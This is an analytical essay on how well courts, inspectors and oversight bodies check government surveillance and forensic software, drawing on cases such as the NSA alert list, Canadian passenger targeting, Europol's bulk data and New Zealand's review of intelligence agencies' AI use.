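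Defence access therefore did not stop STRmix from overtaking a more secretive rival. That access probably wasn't the reason for STRmix's success either. Two government-funded laboratories developed STRmix, and its best-known scientist, John Buckleton, had worked in forensic labs in several countries for decades. STRmix also restricts what visiting experts can do, so its sales are weak evidence of what would happen if a vendor gave experts everything they asked for.

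Cybergenetics blamed its rival's success partly on patent infringement and filed a complaint accusing STRmix's owner and its American distributor of infringing two patents (Cybergenetics, 2019). Patents are public, so the alleged harm differed from a leak of secret code. A federal court dismissed the case in September 2020 because the patents claimed an abstract mathematical idea, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2020), and an appeals court affirmed in August 2021. Siems and colleagues count patents among the protections that would survive disclosure in court, but the ruling helps the vendors' argument in one respect, because a company that can't patent its mathematics has more reason to rely on secrecy.

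Open-source programs offer another test, since anyone can use their code for free. If free code could easily take customers from commercial vendors, programs such as EuroForMix and Lab Retriever should have done so. Siems and colleagues found that only Colorado had made much use of one. It used Lab Retriever and later adopted STRmix, a commercial program.

Past court rulings give established programs an advantage, which helps to explain this. When Cuyahoga County, Ohio, decided to buy TrueAllele, an official document noted that the program had already been through admissibility hearings in six states, and called this "a great advantage for the laboratory." Changing programs also means retraining staff and running new validation studies. However, Siems and colleagues studied the American market, so their findings don't show how well EuroForMix has done elsewhere. The failure of less established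 open programs also doesn't show what would happen if a market leader's code became public.

FST is the only program that a lab dropped soon after a defence review, but New York's own lab had built it, so no company lost a sale. Even if one had, trade-secret law exists to prevent companies from losing customers to competitors who copy their products, not from losing them because an expert found a fault.

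Better evidence would have to come from sales records. Public labs' contracts could show whether customers left a vendor after a court ordered disclosure, and whether they went to a rival whose program had changed suspiciously. Vendors that ask judges for secrecy could supply their own sales figures under seal.

The evidence is thinnest for face recognition. No defence expert appears to have examined a commercial system's weights, so there is no record of whether such access leads to leaks or lost sales. The risk to vendors may also be greater than for DNA software. A competitor that obtained a face recognition model's weights could use them almost immediately, whereas one that obtained TrueAllele's source code would still have to rewrite much of it and validate the new program.

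## Whether closed oversight bodies find and correct faults

The case for inspectors with security clearance depends on whether they find faults and whether somebody then corrects them. Much of the evidence is secret, but the published record covers four cases in some detail:

| Case | Who found the fault | How long it lasted | What changed | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA phone records | Justice Department lawyers | Over two and a half years | A court restricted searches of the records | Nothing for more than four years |
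| Canada's selection of air passengers | NSIRA | Unknown | The border agency promised to review its policies | An edited report |
| Europol's bulk data | European Data Protection Supervisor | At least two years | Lawmakers changed the rules so that Europol could keep the data | The main findings and the order |
| AI in New Zealand's intelligence agencies | Inspector-General | Unknown | The agencies began to fill gaps in their documents | A three-page summary |

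### The NSA's alert list

From May 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spy agency, collected phone records in bulk under orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves such surveillance in secret. The records showed which numbers had called each other, but not what anyone said. Because nearly all of them concerned people under no suspicion, the court allowed analysts to search them only with numbers for which they had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to particular terrorist groups.

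The NSA broke this condition every day. It kept an "alert list" of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts, and a program compared each new batch of records with the list. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list in January 2009, or 11%, had met the standard. The NSA's lawyers had approved the procedure. Some staff apparently believed that the condition applied only to "archived" records, not new ones, an interpretation that the judge said "strains credulity".

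The court did not notice because it relied on the NSA's description of the list. In August 2006 the agency reported that the list held 3,980 numbers and that every foreign one had met the standard, and it gave the court a similar account in every later report. The NSA lawyer who drafted the description had asked colleagues to check it, but nobody corrected it. The agency later admitted that no single person had fully understood how the system worked.

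Justice Department lawyers uncovered the problem when they emailed the NSA after a briefing on 9 January 2009 to check that they had understood the alert list, according to the US government's *Memorandum of US* (2009). The government notified the court six days later. An inspector with access to the list could have found the problem much earlier by checking a few numbers. At the January 2009 proportions, the chance that three numbers picked at random would all have been approved was about 1 in 800.

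There were other breaches besides the alert list. In October 2008 the government had told the court that, over five days that April, 31 analysts had searched the records for 2,373 foreign numbers without the required check, not realising they were using the restricted records. The NSA retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately, but two analysts later searched for 280 more unapproved numbers. A full technical review, which the NSA's director ordered in January 2009, found a second automated tool that had been using unapproved numbers since 2006. In a separate surveillance matter, a filter meant to stop the agency from collecting too much had not worked since a site opened about six months earlier.

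The judge concluded that the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". He barred the NSA from searching the records for intelligence without the court's approval in each case, unless there was an imminent threat to life. This was a stronger remedy than most oversight bodies can impose, but he let the agency keep collecting the records because the government had said they were vital to national security. He asked for better evidence that they were. In nearly three years the programme had produced 275 reports to the FBI, and the government cited three preliminary investigations as examples of success.

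The court let regular searches resume in September 2009. In November the judge still found that the NSA's reports were not detailed enough, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

The public learned none of this until 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about the programme. The government then released court papers, including *Report of the US* (2013), which it had written for the court in August 2009. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, concluded that the collection had no sound legal basis. Congress ended it in 2015. The secret court had made the NSA follow its rules, but a wider argument about whether the programme should exist began only after the leak.

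### How Canada selects air passengers

The most relevant case for border software is NSIRA's *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA)*. The CBSA received data on 33.9 million people flying into Canada in 2019–20 and used it to decide whom to look at more closely. Some officers picked flights and passengers by hand. The automated method used "scenarios", fixed sets of characteristics that the CBSA associates with a particular offence. If a passenger matched every item in a scenario, an officer looked further and could issue a "target", an instruction to officers at the airport to question the passenger on arrival.

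NSIRA's inspectors watched a live demonstration and asked for the evidence behind 12 scenarios. In 11 of them, the agency could not adequately justify the characteristics it had chosen. For nine scenarios, it could not find some of the documents it had cited. Four relied on information more than five years old, and one relied on speculative claims in a newspaper opinion piece. If NSIRA picked the 12 at random, at least two thirds of all the scenarios probably had inadequate support.

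Several of the unsupported characteristics were closely related to nationality, age or sex. The national security scenarios also concentrated on one type of passenger, but the published report omits the description of that type. NSIRA found a risk of discrimination but did not conclude that the agency had discriminated. That would have required data on who was affected, which the agency did not collect.

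The agency also could not show that its scenarios worked. On average, a quarter of targets led to enforcement action or useful intelligence, but the rate for individual scenarios ranged from 4.8% to 72.7%. Nobody could tell whether the scenarios did better than random checks, because the agency did not track the results of those checks.

An agency that keeps poor records can therefore avoid a finding of discrimination. In *Bridges*, the English Court of Appeal treated the police's failure to check for bias as a breach in itself. NSIRA suggested that the British equality duty behind that ruling could be a useful model for Canada. That seems right, because the duty would make missing data the agency's problem instead of the traveller's.

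It is unclear how long the faults had lasted. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada had already published an audit of the automated method's national security uses, *Canada Border Services Agency* (2017). NSIRA still found that the officers who selected passengers had received no specific training on human rights.

NSIRA could only recommend changes. It asked the border agency to document the reasons for each characteristic and to collect the missing data, including results for a comparison group. According to the government's response, the agency agreed with NSIRA's call for stronger oversight and promised to review its policies and training. That promise does not show that the agency withdrew any of the 11 scenarios.

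The public learned much more than in the NSA case. NSIRA published the findings, the sample sizes and many of the success rates. Where it removed a passage, it usually described what was missing, such as the number of scenarios in use. Readers can therefore tell what the inspectors checked and what NSIRA withheld, without learning which travel habits to avoid.

NSIRA has also reviewed Canada's no-fly list, and says the list has benefited from recent improvements such as centralised screening. *Government must take immediate action to address serious concerns*, by the campaign group FIPA, is harsher. It says the review found violations of the law, and calls it the first rigorous and independent review of a system that had existed for 20 years. An inspector's power to choose what to examine does little for travellers if the inspector takes 20 years to examine the system that affects them.

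### Europol's bulk data

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU bodies use personal data, has stronger powers than NSIRA. It can inspect the systems of Europol, the EU's police agency, and give it binding orders. It publishes some of its decisions, so it is not fully closed, but it sees police data that outsiders cannot.

In 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor began an inquiry into large datasets that national police forces had sent to Europol. Europol was storing them without first establishing whether the people in them were suspects, witnesses or unconnected to any crime. The Supervisor admonished Europol in 2020, and on 3 January 2022 ordered it to sort the data within a fixed time or delete it. The Supervisor had started the inquiry on its own initiative, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The action brought by the European Data Protection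 Supervisor (EDPS)* (2023), so nobody had to complain or even know that Europol held their data.

The correction did not last. Many governments considered the data crucial to their investigations. Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing* reports that the French presidency of the Council, where the governments negotiate EU laws, prepared a way to legalise the practice retroactively. Within months the EU amended Europol's founding law, with transitional rules that let Europol keep processing data it already held, under certain conditions.

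The Supervisor sued the European Parliament and the Council, arguing that the change undermined its independence by making its order ineffective. In 2023 the General Court refused to hear the case because the new rules did not directly affect the Supervisor's legal position. On 17 November 2026 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal, although one of its advocates general had advised in 2025 that the Supervisor could sue. The judges did not decide whether the amendment was lawful or whether Europol's use of the data respected fundamental rights (Alexandersson, 2026, *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*), so the Supervisor still had no ruling on these questions more than seven years after the inquiry began.

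Lawmakers are entitled to change a law that an inspector has enforced, and they may have been right that police needed the data. But they could have changed the rules only for future data and let the Supervisor's order take effect. By applying the change to existing data too, lawmakers gave other agencies a reason to think they can put off complying with an order they dislike until the law changes.

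The 2022 amendment lets Europol use personal data to train and test algorithms in research projects, provided it informs the Supervisor before a project starts. A model trained on badly sorted data could learn from the records of people with no connection to crime. Much less is public about the Supervisor's checks on Europol's machine-learning work than about its checks on bulk data, so it is hard to judge whether advance notice has led to any changes.

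More recently, journalists drew attention to possible faults before the Supervisor had publicly reported any. Computer Weekly, Correctiv and Solomon investigated a Europol forensic network and an internal analysis tool called the Pressure Cooker. Oren (2026) reports in *Europol Faces Renewed Scrutiny Over Data Protection Failures* that internal documents described the network's weak password management and poor records of who had opened or changed files. The network held phone records, financial transactions and identity documents, including those of people who had never been suspects. The migration campaign group Front-Lex complained to the Supervisor in July 2026, and by November the Supervisor had begun a fact-finding exercise.

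Europol rejects the allegations and says it had itself approached the Supervisor about whether its systems complied with the rules. The Supervisor may therefore have known more than it had made public, and it has not yet found a new breach. If the allegations about the logs are true, though, they would weaken one of the main arguments for inspecting software, because an inspector can check an officer's account against the logs only if the system keeps reliable ones.

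The Supervisor's workload is likely to grow, because in June 2026 the European Commission proposed a new law that would give Europol more data and a larger role. Bellaert (2026), in *With greater power comes no extra accountability*, argues that the proposal leaves existing gaps in oversight. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) connects the proposal to a wider plan for AI in policing.

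### New Zealand's review of AI

The closest example of a completed closed review of AI comes from New Zealand. Its Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, Brendan Horsley, examined how the domestic security service (NZSIS) and the electronic spy agency (GCSB) use AI. He wrote a classified report and, in June 2026, published a three-page summary, *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026).

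The findings were mostly favourable. Horsley concluded that the agencies had approached AI cautiously, and that neither had let it make decisions or relied on its output to make them. They used it to speed up slow work, such as sorting large amounts of data for people to analyse. But guidance on AI was spread across the agencies' document systems, and some documents did not describe the risks well enough. Horsley recommended one authoritative, up-to-date source of information for each tool. The agencies told him they were filling some of the gaps, and they have set up an expert group to write a risk framework and keep a central list of systems.

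The statement about decisions needs qualifying. If a program sorts a million messages and an analyst reads the top thousand, the analyst makes every decision about those thousand, but the program has in effect decided that nobody will read the rest. A tool that scores travellers works the same way. Horsley's summary does not say whether he tested how often the sorting tools missed something important, and it says only that he had the "impression" that staff understand the need to check results.

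The review's main strength is that it came early. Horsley is discussing with the agencies how to build independent oversight into their procedures while they are still adopting the technology. The NSA's safeguards failed partly because nobody had designed its software to meet the court's conditions, and adding a log or an approval check is much easier before a system goes into use. But the three-page summary gives the public little basis for judging Horsley's work. It does not say how many AI tools the agencies use or how he checked them, and disclosing either would probably be of little use to spies. NSIRA, whose own review of AI is still in progress, published its sample sizes in the passenger case without revealing its targets.

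### What inspectors are not told

An inspector's right to see everything an agency holds may not extend to what a private company holds for it. In *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), the European think tank Interface surveyed intelligence oversight practitioners from eleven democracies about the data that agencies buy from companies, such as phone locations collected for advertising. No delegation reported a binding power to delay or block a contract to buy such data, and all but one said that nobody told them when an agency signed a new one. Most said they could not report publicly on how much of this data the agencies could use. No delegation had inspected transfers of purchased data to other agencies or foreign partners, though most had the authority to do so.

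The last finding is partly a criticism of the inspectors, who had a power and did not use it. The survey relies on self-reports and covers data rather than software. But police also buy access to tools such as Clearview AI, which runs on the company's own database. An inspector could face the same problem there, because the company may hold the only complete log of searches. Interface recommends giving oversight bodies the power to demand information from companies, and requiring agencies to list the databases they can search, including those on somebody else's servers.

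Despite these limits, two European oversight bodies have found faults in how intelligence services buy data. Norway's EOS Committee has repeatedly criticised the country's foreign intelligence service for buying communications metadata, and concluded that this was unlawful. The defence ministry responded by applying the procedures it uses for openly available information, a much weaker remedy than stopping the purchases. In 2018, the Dutch review body CTIVD found that the intelligence services were applying the rules on purchased data badly, and it found shortcomings again in 2024. The government announced improvements in March 2025, about seven years after the first report.

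In both countries the inspectors found the problem and reported it publicly. They could not compel a quick correction, so they kept raising it. If they had been able to suspend new purchases until the agency dealt with the criticism, ministers would have had a reason to act sooner.

### The weakening of American oversight

Inspectors also need to keep their jobs when a government dislikes them. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic-selected members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had criticised the NSA's phone-records programme. That left one member on a board that needs three for a quorum, so it could not open major new projects or issue reports in its own name. Staff could still work, and Interface cites a 2025 staff report on the FBI's use of openly available and commercial data.

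Two of the removed members sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton, who had written the 2009 order about the alert list, ruled that the removals were unlawful. An appeals court suspended his ruling that summer while it considered the case. The law that created the board does not say when a president may remove a member, so the members' independence depended on how judges interpreted that omission.

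In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security, whose officers use the face-scanning app Mobile Fortify, dismissed nearly all the staff of three internal oversight offices. One investigated civil rights complaints, another dealt with conditions in immigration detention, and the third helped people who had problems with immigration applications. The department said the offices had obstructed immigration enforcement. After campaign groups sued, the department said in May 2025 that the offices still existed and that it would staff them to do the work the law required.

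Unlike NSIRA, these offices were not independent, since they belonged to the department they monitored. But they had access to internal records and accepted complaints from people whom officers had wrongly identified. An office that exists in law but has lost its experienced staff may take years to regain the ability to investigate software.

The Department of Homeland Security's own watchdogs had previously found serious faults. Interface cites a 2023 internal report which found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement and other parts of the department had broken federal law in how they bought mobile phone location data. A department is least likely to volunteer findings of this kind, and it can remove the people who might make them far more easily than it can defeat them in court.

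### The objection that only failures become known

Supporters of closed oversight can reply that this record is unfair because failures make news, while the public does not hear about faults that an inspector quietly persuades an agency to fix. They are partly right, because the public would not know about the 2009 order if Snowden had not leaked documents, and other secret corrections may have worked well.

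However, some oversight bodies also publish favourable findings. NSIRA reported that the border agency's automated scenarios complied with Canada's customs law, but criticised the evidence for them. Horsley's summary was mostly positive. If a body publishes both good and bad findings, readers can judge it without waiting for a scandal. The objection applies mainly to bodies that publish little, and they could answer it by publishing more.

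The hidden part of the record could also make oversight look better than it is, because outsiders do not hear about faults that inspectors missed unless somebody else finds them. The NSA's alert list ran for over two and a half years before anyone told the court, and British inspectors accepted false information from MI5 until the BBC exposed it.

A standard method for estimating animal populations could also roughly estimate how many faults inspectors miss. Suppose that over several years inspectors find 20 faults in police software, and that journalists, defence lawyers and whistleblowers separately find 10, of which 4 are also on the inspectors' list. The inspectors caught 4 of the 10 faults the others found, or 40%. If they catch 40% of all faults, there are about 50. The two lists contain 26 different faults, so about 24 remain that nobody has found.

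The estimate assumes that inspectors and journalists search independently. If both mostly notice the obvious faults, their lists will overlap too much and the true total will be higher than 50. If journalists concentrate on agencies that inspectors neglect, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. Inspectors would also have to publish a count of the faults they found, with enough detail for outsiders to recognise those on both lists. Britain's IPCO already reports on errors each year, so it could do this without revealing how any system works.
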